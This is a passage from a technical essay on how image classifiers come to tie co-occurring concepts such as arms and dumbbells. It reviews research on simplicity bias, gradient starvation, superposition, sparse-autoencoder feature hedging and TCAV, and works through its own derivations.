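Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with artificial data in which they could control how simple each feature was. Each example was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to tell two classes apart. One number separated the classes with a single threshold. The other 49 each required four thresholds, because the classes alternated in five bands.

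To find out which numbers a trained network used, researchers replaced some of them with values from other randomly chosen examples, which removed their connection with the label. Scrambling the simple number reduced the network to guessing, while scrambling all 49 complex ones did not change its answers and barely changed its scores. A network given one simple number and 249 complex ones behaved the same way. When the researchers removed the simple number, networks trained on just as many examples reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so those were not too hard to learn.

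In one experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks, including GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, relied only on the digit. Randomising the vehicle did not affect their scores, although GoogLeNet could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

As in Case 1, the two features always agree in these networks' training data, so the labels fit both equally well. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple number so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex number, now with seven bands, still allowed 100%. Networks of six different sizes relied only on the noisy number and reached 94% to 95% on new examples, even after a search for better training settings. Without that number in the data, they reached 100%, so relying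 on it made them less accurate even on the training distribution.

It is unclear how far simplicity bias extends to photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because features are easier to define in them. They define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer, which are much shallower than those used for ImageNet. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also objects that earlier measures depend on carefully controlled datasets, and treats the bias's role as varying between types of image task.

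It is unclear whether a bias towards simple features would favour the dumbbell or the arm. A patch of skin colour is a very simple feature, so training may favour it over the dumbbell. But a whole arm changes shape as it bends and may be in a sleeve, while a dumbbell is rigid and comes in a few standard shapes, so training may favour the dumbbell over the whole arm.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network uses, and gradient starvation may explain why the network then fails to learn another. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how the most frequent features of a class slow the learning of the less frequent ones.

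The explanation depends on how classifiers measure error. Most use cross-entropy, which is low when a network gives the correct label a high probability. With two classes, the influence of a photograph on the next change to the weights is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^m)

where m is the margin, the amount by which the score favours the correct class. At a margin of 0 this is 0.5. At a margin of 4 it is 0.018, about 28 times smaller. Suppose that a network learns to detect arms first and that arms alone give most dumbbell photographs a margin of 4. Those photographs then have little further influence on the weights, although they are also the ones from which the network could have learned about dumbbells.

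Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues prove in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) that this can affect what a network ends up learning as well as how fast it learns. If the training examples mix two features, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers two classes and very wide networks, whose output is close to a linear function of their weights. It also includes a weight penalty, so it is closer to Case 2 with a penalty than without one.

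In a small demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points on a plane. When a straight line could just barely separate the groups, the network used only the points' horizontal position, even with longer training, weight decay or a different optimiser. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that no straight line could separate the groups, the network used the vertical position as well.

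Their best-known test uses coloured digits. The network has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a digit's shape can give at most 75% accuracy. The digits are red or green, and the colour matches the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%, so the shapes were learnable.

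This result is partly an example of Case 3, although it looks like a clear failure. In training, the odds that the colour indicates the correct label are at least 4 to 1, compared with only 3 to 1 for the shape. If the errors in the two are independent, the best guess is to follow the colour whenever they disagree. A classifier that did this would be right 10% of the time on the test data, worse than the network's 23.7%. The test shows how badly a sensible rule can fail when a correlation reverses, but it is poor evidence that the network learned the wrong rule from its data.

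Their experiment with photographs of celebrities is more telling because hair is normally visible in a portrait, so a network classifying hair color has less need to rely on the person's gender. A ResNet-50 was trained to tell blond hair from dark hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs. The network was right 94.61% of the time overall but only 40.35% of the time for blond men, the worst group. A modified training method more than doubled accuracy for blond men, so the photographs contained enough information about their hair. However, overall accuracy fell by about three percentage points, which suggests that relying on gender had helped somewhat on photographs like those used in training.

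Pezeshki and colleagues imagine a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book's games, so nothing in training pushes it to learn chess. They see no harm in learning the arrows, only in failing to learn chess as well. Similarly, a network that has learned both the arm and the dumbbell may still recognise a dumbbell without an arm, while one that has learned only the arm can't. Pezeshki and colleagues add that gradient starvation can help when new data resemble the training data, because it keeps a network from fitting minor features that would not generalise.

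### Predictive features and easy features

A feature can be easy to use for reasons other than simplicity. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that they could partly predict, before training a network, which features it would prefer. They made images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained probes on the activations of networks whose weights were still random. Colour was the easiest to read from these untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture.

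They then trained networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label equally well. Colour was much easier to read from the trained network than shape when those two were paired, and shape was easier to read than texture. The order was the same for AlexNet and ResNet-50, two widely used image networks. Training sometimes made the less readable feature harder to read than it had been before training, but usually did not remove it.

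A probe can show that a network represents a feature without showing that the network relies on it. Hermann and Lampinen tested reliance using lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which one linear layer could compute. The other half contained a difficult feature based on exclusive-or, which for two inputs means checking whether they differ. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, but a five-layer network relied more on the easy feature even when the easy feature matched only 80% of the time. The network had 256 training examples, though, which may have been too few to learn the difficult feature reliably.

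Hermann and colleagues later distinguished more carefully between a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). When two features in their artificial data were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

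One of their experiments resembles the dumbbell and arm case. Each image contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, and the researchers varied the sizes of the shapes. When the two were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew relative to the square. When the circle was larger by a fixed ratio, the network was biased towards it even when it was less predictive than the square. A forearm and hand often cover more of a photograph than the dumbbell does, so size alone could increase reliance on the arm. The strengths of 1 and 3 in Case 1 represent this difference in size.

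The effect also appears in more natural images. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds placed on different backgrounds, with the bird itself 99% predictive of the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more than it would for the best possible classifier. This comparison measures excess reliance on the background directly, unlike the result with coloured digits. Making the background smaller or removing its colour reduced the problem.

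### Where the two-input model fails

Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks are not biased towards the more available feature. This is compatible with Case 1 because the two use different measures. Their proof assumes that features hardly vary within a class, so the two features almost always agree. Under that assumption, their formula for the function a linear network learns gives contributions of 0.1 and 0.9 for features with strengths 1 and 3, as in Case 1. They call the network unbiased because a further change in either strength would rescale the learned function without changing its shape. Their linear networks also showed little bias in experiments, probably because the features there were less closely correlated and the data could determine the weights, as in Case 2.

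They prove that a network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, does have the bias. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the higher score, which is its availability multiplied by a number that rises with its predictivity. By their formula, a feature that is right 80% of the time has more influence than one that is right 90% of the time once it is about 1.5 times as available. The proof uses an approximation of the network, and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure, so the proof establishes the direction of the bias but not its size.

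*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) supports part of the linear explanation with a theoretical analysis of the directions in which a network learns fastest. They correspond to the sum of the weights in Case 2. Features that dominate most of the training examples lie along these directions and still contribute more to the output after training converges. This can happen even when the margin is controlled, so the known bias of training toward large margins is not the only cause.

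In the plain version of Case 2, training removes the arm given enough time, but this may not happen in deep networks. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a ReLU network with two layers of weights in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The correct label depended on whether two of the inputs differed, and a third input agreed with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The network learned the third input first, and exponentially fast.

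They prove that when λ is small enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third input agrees with the label and 0% where it doesn't. This happens even when the network trains for as long as it would need to learn the correct rule if the third input were absent. Much as in gradient starvation, the third input gives most examples a large margin, which reduces their influence. The proof doesn't cover unlimited training.

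In their simulations with a weaker correlation, the network did eventually learn the correct rule. Its response to the third input grew and then shrank, and around step 500 several units began to respond to the two relevant inputs. Other units continued to respond to the third, so the network ended up using both. For a simplified network with a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the response to the correct feature grows at the rate

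R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This falls from 0.40 to 0.09 when exceptions go from one example in ten to one in a hundred, so learning becomes more than four times slower. In Case 2 the same change would slow the correction tenfold. Both calculations depend on the proportion of exceptions, but the number of examples matters too.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain the effect of simplicity bias by comparing learning to compressing a file. A simple rule is short to write down, but the file must also list the cases the rule gets wrong. With few examples, the rule and its list of errors can still take less space than a complicated rule. The list grows as examples are added, and eventually the complicated rule takes less space. More data can therefore rule out a simple shortcut, but it can also make it worthwhile to learn a complicated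 cue that is unreliable elsewhere. In their tests on partly artificial data, the features that networks used changed with the amount of data as the theory predicts.

Most of these experiments used only two classes, and the easy feature almost solved the task by itself. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and most photographed arms come without a dumbbell, so an arm isn't enough to identify the dumbbell class. A network is therefore unlikely to rely on the arm completely. Partial reliance, as in Case 3, is much easier to explain.

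## How tied concepts are stored inside a network

A network that links arms with dumbbells may have a separate feature for each and combine them only in the last layer. Or it may have a single feature for an arm holding a dumbbell, which the last layer uses. The dumbbell score could rise when an arm appears in either case, so the rise alone does not show how the network stores the two concepts.

### Two features or one

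In the toy rule from earlier, the dumbbell score is 2d + a. One network could compute d and a in separate units and give them weights of 2 and 1. Another could have a single unit whose activation is already 2d + a, with a weight of 1. Both networks give every image the same dumbbell score, so no test based only on this score can distinguish them, including removing the arm from a photograph and measuring the change in score.

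An arm alone and a half-hidden dumbbell alone both give the single unit an activation of 1. With separate units, the arm gives the dumbbell unit an activation of 0 and the arm unit an activation of 1, while the half-hidden dumbbell gives them activations of 0.5 and 0.

A single unit can also respond to the combination and to neither object alone:

| Storage | Dumbbell and arm | Dumbbell alone | Arm alone |
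|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units for d and a | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| One unit for the sum, d + a | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One unit for the combination, max(0, d + a − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing a layer's responses to bare dumbbells and to arms alone, as suggested earlier, would help show whether a network stores the two concepts in separate units or as a sum in one unit. A second test is to change the last-layer weights. If the units are separate, setting the arm unit's weight to zero removes the arm's contribution and leaves the dumbbell's intact. No last-layer weight can do this when one unit stores the sum, because the weight scales both contributions together.

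A layer can hold several of these arrangements at once, so a network with a unit that responds to the combination may also have separate features for each object.

### Why limited room favours one feature

A layer has a fixed number of units, and a network may need more features than that. Suppose it has room for only one direction to store both the dumbbell signal x_d and the arm signal x_a. As before, both are standardised and r is their correlation. A direction at angle θ from the dumbbell axis stores x_d cos θ + x_a sin θ, whose variance is

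1 + r sin 2θ

For positive r this is largest at 45 degrees, where the direction stores the sum of the two signals divided by √2. Its variance is 1 + r, out of a total of 2 for the two signals, so it keeps a share of

(1 + r) / 2

The sum of the two signals carries 97.5% of the variance at r = 0.95, 75% at r = 0.5, and 50% at r = 0. At r = 0.95, the remaining 2.5% lies along the difference between the signals. The network needs this difference to tell them apart, but gradient descent learns it slowly.

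The sum's advantage is smaller than it appears from these figures. A network could store only the dumbbell and predict the arm from it, which accounts for a share of (1 + r²)/2, or 95.1% at r = 0.95. If only the dumbbell mattered for the task, storing it alone would be best. A merged feature is therefore the better use of limited room only when the task requires both signals.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tests this with small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Some features came in correlated sets. The features in a set were always active together or not at all, but their strengths varied independently.

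The outcome depended on how many dimensions the network had for the number of pairs. With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the network stored the members of each pair at right angles, so they did not interfere with each other. This was impossible with three pairs in two dimensions, and the members of a pair ended up side by side. When there was room for only one member of a pair, the network stored (a + b)/√2 and dropped (a − b)/√2, as in the calculation above.

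Whether paired features merged also depended on how often they were active. In an experiment with three pairs, all three stayed separate when each pair was active in at most about 5% of examples, but each collapsed into a single feature when active in roughly 25% to 50%. For features built this way, the correlation within a pair is 3(1 − p)/(4 − 3p), where p is the share of examples in which the pair is active. It falls from 0.74 at 5% to 0.60 at 50%, so the pairs merged even as their correlation weakened. Rare features can overlap with little interference because few are active at once, and a ReLU can remove the small errors this causes.

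There are two reasons to doubt that an ImageNet classifier merges arms and dumbbells completely. First, dumbbells are the labelled object in only about one photograph in a thousand. Second, the correlation between arms and dumbbells across the whole collection is far below r = 0.95. Under the earlier assumptions (arms in 80% of dumbbell photographs and 17% of the others), it is only about 0.05, so the sum of the two signals would keep 53% of the variance, hardly more than either signal alone.

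A narrower concept than arms could be tied much more closely to the weights. Suppose a hand gripping a bar is visible in 80% of dumbbell and barbell photographs but in 0.1% of other photographs. The correlation between the grip and the weights is then about 0.70, and their sum keeps 85% of the variance. If a network forms a merged feature, it is more likely to join the weights to a gripping hand than to arms in general.

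A network can also store two concepts as overlapping directions, an arrangement between two separate features and one merged feature. If the arm and dumbbell directions have a cosine of 0.5, one unit of activation along the arm direction also measures as half a unit along the dumbbell direction. The dumbbell score can then depend on arms even if the last layer uses only the dumbbell direction. The two concepts remain separable because their directions are not parallel.

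This overlap can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words that occur in internet texts. The networks represented words that often occur together in directions that reinforced each other, so the overlap helped the reconstruction instead of only adding noise. ReLUs still guarded against false positives. By analogy, letting an arm slightly raise the dumbbell reading helps when a dumbbell is probably there. But this study used text, and both sets of experiments rewarded reconstruction, whereas an ImageNet classifier only needs to keep what helps it name the class.

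### Unrelated concepts that share a unit

A unit can respond to two concepts without having learned a tie between them. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, such as dumbbells and cat ears. These concepts may share a unit because they hardly ever appear together, so the network seldom has to represent both at once. Arms and dumbbells, in contrast, may share a unit because they appear together so often that the network loses little by not distinguishing them.

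In the toy models, two features that were never active together took opposite directions along the same line, so a positive value meant one feature and a negative value the other. This fits the variance formula, in which the difference between two signals keeps more variance than their sum when r is negative. But the correlation between two rare objects is close to zero even if they never appear together. If each occurs in 1% of images, r is about −0.01. They can then share a line mainly because confusion is so rare. If they occur independently at that rate, both are present in only one image in 10,000.

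The photographs that strongly activate a unit can help show whether it is polysemantic or tied. For a polysemantic unit, some should show dumbbells and others cats, with almost none showing both. For a tied unit, most should show an arm and a dumbbell together, but a unit that responds only to dumbbells could produce the same pattern.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which the network makes concepts overlap because they are related. In its example, features for a hand game overlap with one another, and so do features for a coin, but the two groups do not overlap. It argues that treating such features as independent directions loses information about how they are related.

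Training several networks and checking which overlaps recur can help identify ties, since accidental overlaps should differ from run to run, but it can miss ties that come from the data. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measures how well the arrangement of class directions agrees across ten training runs. With six classes in two dimensions, agreement was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 for inputs correlated in pairs, and 0.92 when the correlation extended across all of them. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. Correlation makes overlaps recur, but the effect is weak for separate pairs in the larger networks. An arm-dumbbell tie could therefore come from the data even if it appeared in one network and not in another.

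### What correlated data allow a network to recover

It may still be possible to separate two concepts that a network has mixed. Research on disentangled representations studies this question, aiming for representations in which each number corresponds to one property of the scene, such as an object's size or the viewing angle.

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on images with known properties, and correlated pairs of those properties in most of the training sets. The models were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of codes and reconstruct it from them. Their training favours statistically independent codes.

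In one set of images of simple three-dimensional shapes, large objects appeared mostly at certain viewing angles. Size and angle were harder to separate in the codes when they were correlated, with a difficulty score of 0.38 at the strongest correlation and 0.08 at none. The median score for uncorrelated pairs of properties was about 0.09 at every correlation strength. When the correlation was strong, one code typically tracked size and angle changing together, and another tracked departures from that pattern. These codes correspond to the sum and the difference in the variance calculation.

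Träuble and colleagues prove that this mixing follows from the training objective. A model with independent codes for size and angle would generate every combination, including ones missing from the data, so it would fit the data worse than a model with mixed codes. The proof assumes that the codes are independent and that the true properties are not, so it does not apply directly to a classifier.

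By the definitions used here, size and angle had a shared representation but could still be separated. With 100 labelled images, a linear correction reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. At a somewhat weaker correlation, the score fell from 0.26 to 0.10, almost the level of uncorrelated pairs. One model also reconstructed images with combinations of size and angle that had essentially zero probability in training.

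Another approach, which needed no labels of the properties, was to train models on pairs of images that differed in exactly one property, without telling them which. Träuble and colleagues found that these models separated the properties much better, often perfectly, even though the pairs kept the original correlation. They suggest that neighbouring video frames could supply such pairs. For dumbbells, a video of a hand letting go of the weight would contain the relevant change. But real gym footage is much harder than simple shapes, because the hand covers the handle and both move together.

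All of this depends on some variation that distinguishes the two concepts. If the arm and the dumbbell always appear together, as in Case 1, we cannot tell from the data whether a feature stands for the dumbbell, the arm or a mixture. The network could still separate them with an added assumption, such as that a rigid metal object and a bending limb are different things, but it could not get that assumption from the co-occurrence alone.

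ImageNet is less extreme because it has many arms without dumbbells. Even if every dumbbell came with an arm, the training images would fix three of the four values of a dumbbell feature: 0 for an empty scene, 0 for an arm alone and 1 for both. They would not fix its value for a dumbbell alone, which is 1 if the feature equals d and 0 if it equals d × a. A few photographs of dumbbells alone could in principle distinguish the two, though training may give so few examples little weight.

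### How sparse autoencoders merge features

When nobody has labelled the concepts, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to look for them. Given a layer's activations h, it computes a longer list z of feature strengths, called latents, and reconstructs the activations from them:

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, the W's and b's are learned weights and constants, and σ sets weak or negative values to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ while keeping most latents at zero. Ideally, each latent then stands for one concept. But a sparse autoencoder is under the same pressure as a network with limited room, so it can merge features that the network keeps apart.

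Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, demonstrate this with two features at right angles in a space of 50 dimensions. In one test, the second feature could appear only when the first was present, as if every dumbbell came with an arm. A sparse autoencoder with a single latent learned the first feature, as it should, but mixed in the rarer second one at about a quarter of the strength. The researchers call this feature hedging. It happens when a correlated feature has no latent of its own, because including part of that feature lowers the reconstruction error.

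How much two features mix depends on how often they occur together. Chanin and colleagues calculate the error curve when the common feature appears alone in 30% of examples and with the rarer one in 10%. Without a sparsity penalty, the best single direction contains the rarer feature at 0.30 times the strength of the common one. Swapping the two percentages raises this to 0.85. A sparse autoencoder trained on such data would show one feature for "arm with dumbbell", although the activations contain two unrelated directions.

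When the two features were only loosely correlated, a strong sparsity penalty prevented hedging, and a sparse autoencoder with a latent for each feature learned both correctly. If one feature never appears without the other, a different problem, called feature absorption, can arise. The autoencoder activates fewer latents by using one for "arm with dumbbell" and switching off its arm latent whenever that one is active. A person inspecting the latents would see a dumbbell latent that also represents an arm, and an arm latent that fails to activate on photographs of dumbbells. Adding latents reduces hedging but makes absorption worse.

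Chanin and colleagues also measured hedging in language models, using sparse autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging occurred in all of them and was much worse in the narrow ones. Because there is no complete list of a real network's true features, they measured how existing latents changed when new ones were added. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead provides large artificial datasets with known, correlated features. In tests on these datasets, as in language models, good reconstruction did not reliably mean that the latents matched the features.

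### Tests on vision networks

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list merging co-occurring concepts as a known failure of sparse autoencoders. They tested sparse autoencoders trained on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, the second of which learns from images without class labels. They matched latents to concepts that people had marked in the images. Because a latent can match a concept by responding to something that accompanies it, they then made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird's belly changing from plain to striped. The latents matched to the new attribute should switch on, and those matched to the old one should switch off.

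The two tests can give different results. Larger sets of latents matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed, and moderate sizes gave the best balance. This supports the suspicion that some good matches are due to co-occurrence, though a latent may also fail the second test for other reasons, such as the concept being spread over several latents. The equivalent test for dumbbells would use a pair of images that differ only in whether a hand is holding the weight.

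Some evidence suggests that sparse autoencoders can isolate hands. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) applied four types of sparse autoencoder to DINOv2 activations for photographs from ten ImageNet classes, none of which are people. In three types, latents commonly occurred together. In the fourth, SpaDE, only certain pairs did, and it had latents for hands, faces and fish fins. This suggests that DINOv2 has a usable hand feature even in photographs labelled for other things. It is weaker evidence about classifiers, because their training rewards only features that help to name the class.

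In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) report the opposite failure, in which sparse autoencoders often split one visual concept over several latents, leaving holes in the area that each should cover. They attribute this partly to the autoencoders treating each image patch separately. Their alternative encourages neighbouring patches to share features and has a second component for edges and small objects. It recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 settings with artificial data, and gave more coherent regions on DINOv2. With a held dumbbell, it might join the parts of the arm, but it might also join the hand to the handle it grips.

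### Detecting a concept and changing it

A feature that tracks one concept may also control others. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The study varied how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. It used no images, so its results are only suggestive for arms and dumbbells.

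Probes identified the concepts about as well as before until the correlation between concepts in their training sentences reached 0.5, and then got worse. Most sparse autoencoders performed worse than probes at correlations up to 0.9. One type, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, performed consistently even at complete correlation. Like the paired images of Träuble and colleagues, the sentence pairs supply information that single examples lack.

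Mueller and colleagues kept the language models' weights fixed and changed only the sentences used to train the probes and sparse autoencoders. The experiment therefore shows how correlated examples affect these tools, but not what happens to a network that itself learns from correlated data, as an image classifier does with dumbbells and arms.

They then steered the models by setting the latent that best tracked a concept to five times its highest normal activation. This usually changed the intended concept, but often changed several others too. To measure this, they divided the intended effect by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the tests. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, but they are spread over at least seven other values, so each is usually smaller than the intended effect.

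Steering two latents at once gave almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects did not come from interference between latents. The scores also did not fall consistently as the correlation in the tools' training data rose from 0.1 to 0.9, so that correlation was probably not the main cause. Finding separate latents for arms and dumbbells would therefore not be enough. One would also have to change the arm latent and check that the dumbbell score behaves as expected.

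### The barbell feature in two classifiers

A more direct comparison concerns the barbell, the ImageNet class closest to the dumbbell. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Both were trained on ImageNet.

Kondapaneni and colleagues cut the images that the networks classified as barbells into patches and broke down the ResNet-50's activations for those patches into ten patterns, which they call concepts. One concept responded mainly to hands and arms lifting a barbell. They then fitted a linear formula to predict this concept's strength from ViT-S's activations. The predictions were poor, too low for images of people around gym equipment and too high for images dominated by weight plates.

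ChatGPT-4o, a language model with vision, described two of the resulting image sets, the first as people doing strength training and the second as mostly equipment, with fewer people. Only the first set illustrates a concept found in a network, the ResNet-50. The second shows where the prediction from ViT-S was too high, and it need not correspond to any concept that ViT-S uses. The two sets therefore don't show that one network has a concept for a barbell with arms and the other has one for a barbell without arms.

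Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that ViT-S seems to lack a feature for hands lifting weights. Their method detected a missing feature when they deliberately created a difference between two networks. They trained one network on bird photographs in which a pink square marked a single species, and another on photographs in which the square carried no information. The second network's activations could not predict the first one's pink-square concept at all.

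The evidence for the barbell is less clear. Many of the ResNet-50's strongest images also contain the upright supports of a squat rack, so the concept may include more than hands and a bar. A linear prediction can also fail when the information is present in a form it cannot use, or when the penalty that keeps the formula simple removes a weak signal.

The comparison shows that networks trained on the same photographs can learn different internal features. It also makes a combined feature for hands and weights plausible in a ResNet-50, as the grip calculation would suggest. The ResNet-50 may still tell hands from barbells using other features, and ViT-S may rely on arms just as much through separate features. Kondapaneni and colleagues extracted the concept from images that the networks had classified as barbells, so a general arm detector and a detector of hands on a bar could look much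 the same in their results.

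## Measuring one concept when another always comes with it

Researchers can choose a concept in advance and collect example images of it, rather than extract concepts from a network, as Kondapaneni and colleagues did with the barbell. But photographs of dumbbells usually show arms too, and photographs of muscular arms may show gyms. A measurement based on such images can make two concepts seem linked in the network when they are linked only in the photographs.

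### From example images to a direction

A common tool is the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a layer that stands for a concept. Kim and colleagues, who introduced it, estimate it in four steps:

1. Collect photographs that show the concept, such as arms, and a comparison set, such as random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record one layer's activations for each photograph.
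3. Train a linear classifier, which is a kind of probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the side with the arm photographs.

Some later methods use the covariance between the activations and the concept's labels instead of a classifier. When the labels are "present" and "absent", the covariance points from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it.

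Because a probe cannot show reliance, Kim and colleagues added a second stage, testing with CAVs (TCAV). Let h be a layer's activations for a photograph, g_k(h) the score for class k that the rest of the network computes from them, and v the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity S is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along v:

S = ∇g_k(h) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which this rate is positive:

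TCAV = (photographs of class k with S > 0) / (all photographs of class k)

A score of 0.9 for arms would mean that in 90% of dumbbell photographs, making the activations slightly more arm-like raises the network's score for dumbbells. Even a random set of photographs yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random comparison photographs. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. The arm photographs stay the same in every run, so the test can't reveal a bias in them.

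### The dumbbell test

For the dumbbell test, Kim and colleagues collected 30 photographs of each concept from an image search engine. "Arms" ranked above the alternatives, which the paper calls only "other concepts". The chart that includes this result covers the layers of GoogLeNet from mixed3a up to the class scores, and the last three layers of Inception V3, mixed_8 to mixed_10.

The result depends on which other concepts were tested. TCAV ranks only the concepts a researcher supplies, so a concept can easily rank first if the others have little to do with dumbbells. "Hand", "person" or "gym" might have scored higher than "arms". The chart also shows a relative version of TCAV, which compares photographs of each concept with photographs of the others. The direction for arms therefore separates arms from these particular alternatives, and different alternatives would have given a different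 direction.

The arm photographs could also have contributed other cues. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues sorted images of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO". The top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits and ties. Kim and colleagues suggest sorting images this way to find biases in the example images. If many of the 30 arm photographs showed weightlifters, the direction for arms would partly point towards gyms, or even dumbbells, and we would expect the dumbbell score to rise along it.

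TCAV also measures only whether the class score rises, not by how much. If the CAV points exactly along a, all four toy rules from earlier (2d + a, 2d + d × a, d + 2a and 3 × d × a) give arms a TCAV score of 1 on photographs that contain some dumbbell. So does 2d + 0.001a, where the arm hardly matters. TCAV therefore can't distinguish between the rules that the class visualisation also failed to tell apart.

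TCAV can also miss a network's reliance on a concept. Suppose again that the dumbbell score can't rise above 2, and that it is already at that cap in 70% of the dumbbell photographs. Moving towards "arm" raises the dumbbell score only in the other 30%, which gives a TCAV score of 0.3. Since 0.5 is the neutral value, this seems to show that arms usually lower the dumbbell score, when they never do.

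Even so, the dumbbell test adds to the evidence from the 2015 pictures, because it measures how the score changes around real photographs of dumbbells. It is still only indirect evidence that the network relies on arms, because it shifts the activations slightly along an estimated direction instead of adding an arm to the photograph or removing one.

A controlled experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how better examples can help. They trained four networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions matched the class from one network to another. Testing the networks on images without captions showed roughly how much each depended on the picture itself, and TCAV's results closely matched these tests. Fifty people shown heat maps of important pixels identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. To estimate the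 direction for captions, the researchers shuffled all the other pixels, so those examples showed a caption without a recognisable cab. They describe no similar step for the arm photographs.

### Separate directions that look almost the same

The following derivation is this text's own. It shows that example images can make two concepts look tied in a network that keeps them completely separate. Suppose that a layer stores dumbbells along a direction u and arms along a direction v at right angles to it, both of length 1:

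h = x_d u + x_a v

As before, x_d and x_a are the standardised dumbbell and arm signals. Their correlation in the images used for the measurement is r. The covariance of the activations with each signal gives the two CAVs:

dumbbell CAV = u + r v

arm CAV = r u + v

Their dot product is 2r, and each has length √(1 + r²), so their cosine is

2r / (1 + r²)

At r = 0.7 this is 0.94, although the network's own directions have a cosine of 0.

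Suppose that of 200 images, 85 show both a dumbbell and an arm, 85 show neither, 15 show only a dumbbell and 15 show only an arm. The correlation between the two objects is then 0.7. An arm appears in 85% of the images with a dumbbell and 15% of those without. If each object shifts the activation by one step along its own direction, the average activations of these two groups differ by one step along the dumbbell direction and by 0.7 of a step along the arm direction.

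A regression that uses both concepts avoids this. It looks for the directions B_d and B_a that best fit

h = x_d B_d + x_a B_a + error

and finds B_d = u and B_a = v, because it in effect compares images with and without a dumbbell among those that match in whether they show an arm. The cost is less precision, since only images where the two objects come apart help to separate them. For the same precision, the regression needs 1/(1 − r²) times as many images as it would with uncorrelated concepts.

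Fitting a linear probe separately for each concept gives results between these two. If the layer has no noise, the probe for dumbbells can cancel out the arm. If the layer has independent noise of variance s² in every direction, a least-squares probe for dumbbells points along (1 + s² − r²)u + r s² v, which gets closer to the covariance result as the noise increases. The table uses s² = 0.1.

| Correlation r | Cosine, covariance CAVs | Cosine, separate probes | Cosine, joint regression | Images needed for joint regression |
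|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.0 times |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0 | 1.1 times |
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0 | 2.0 times |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0 | 10.3 times |

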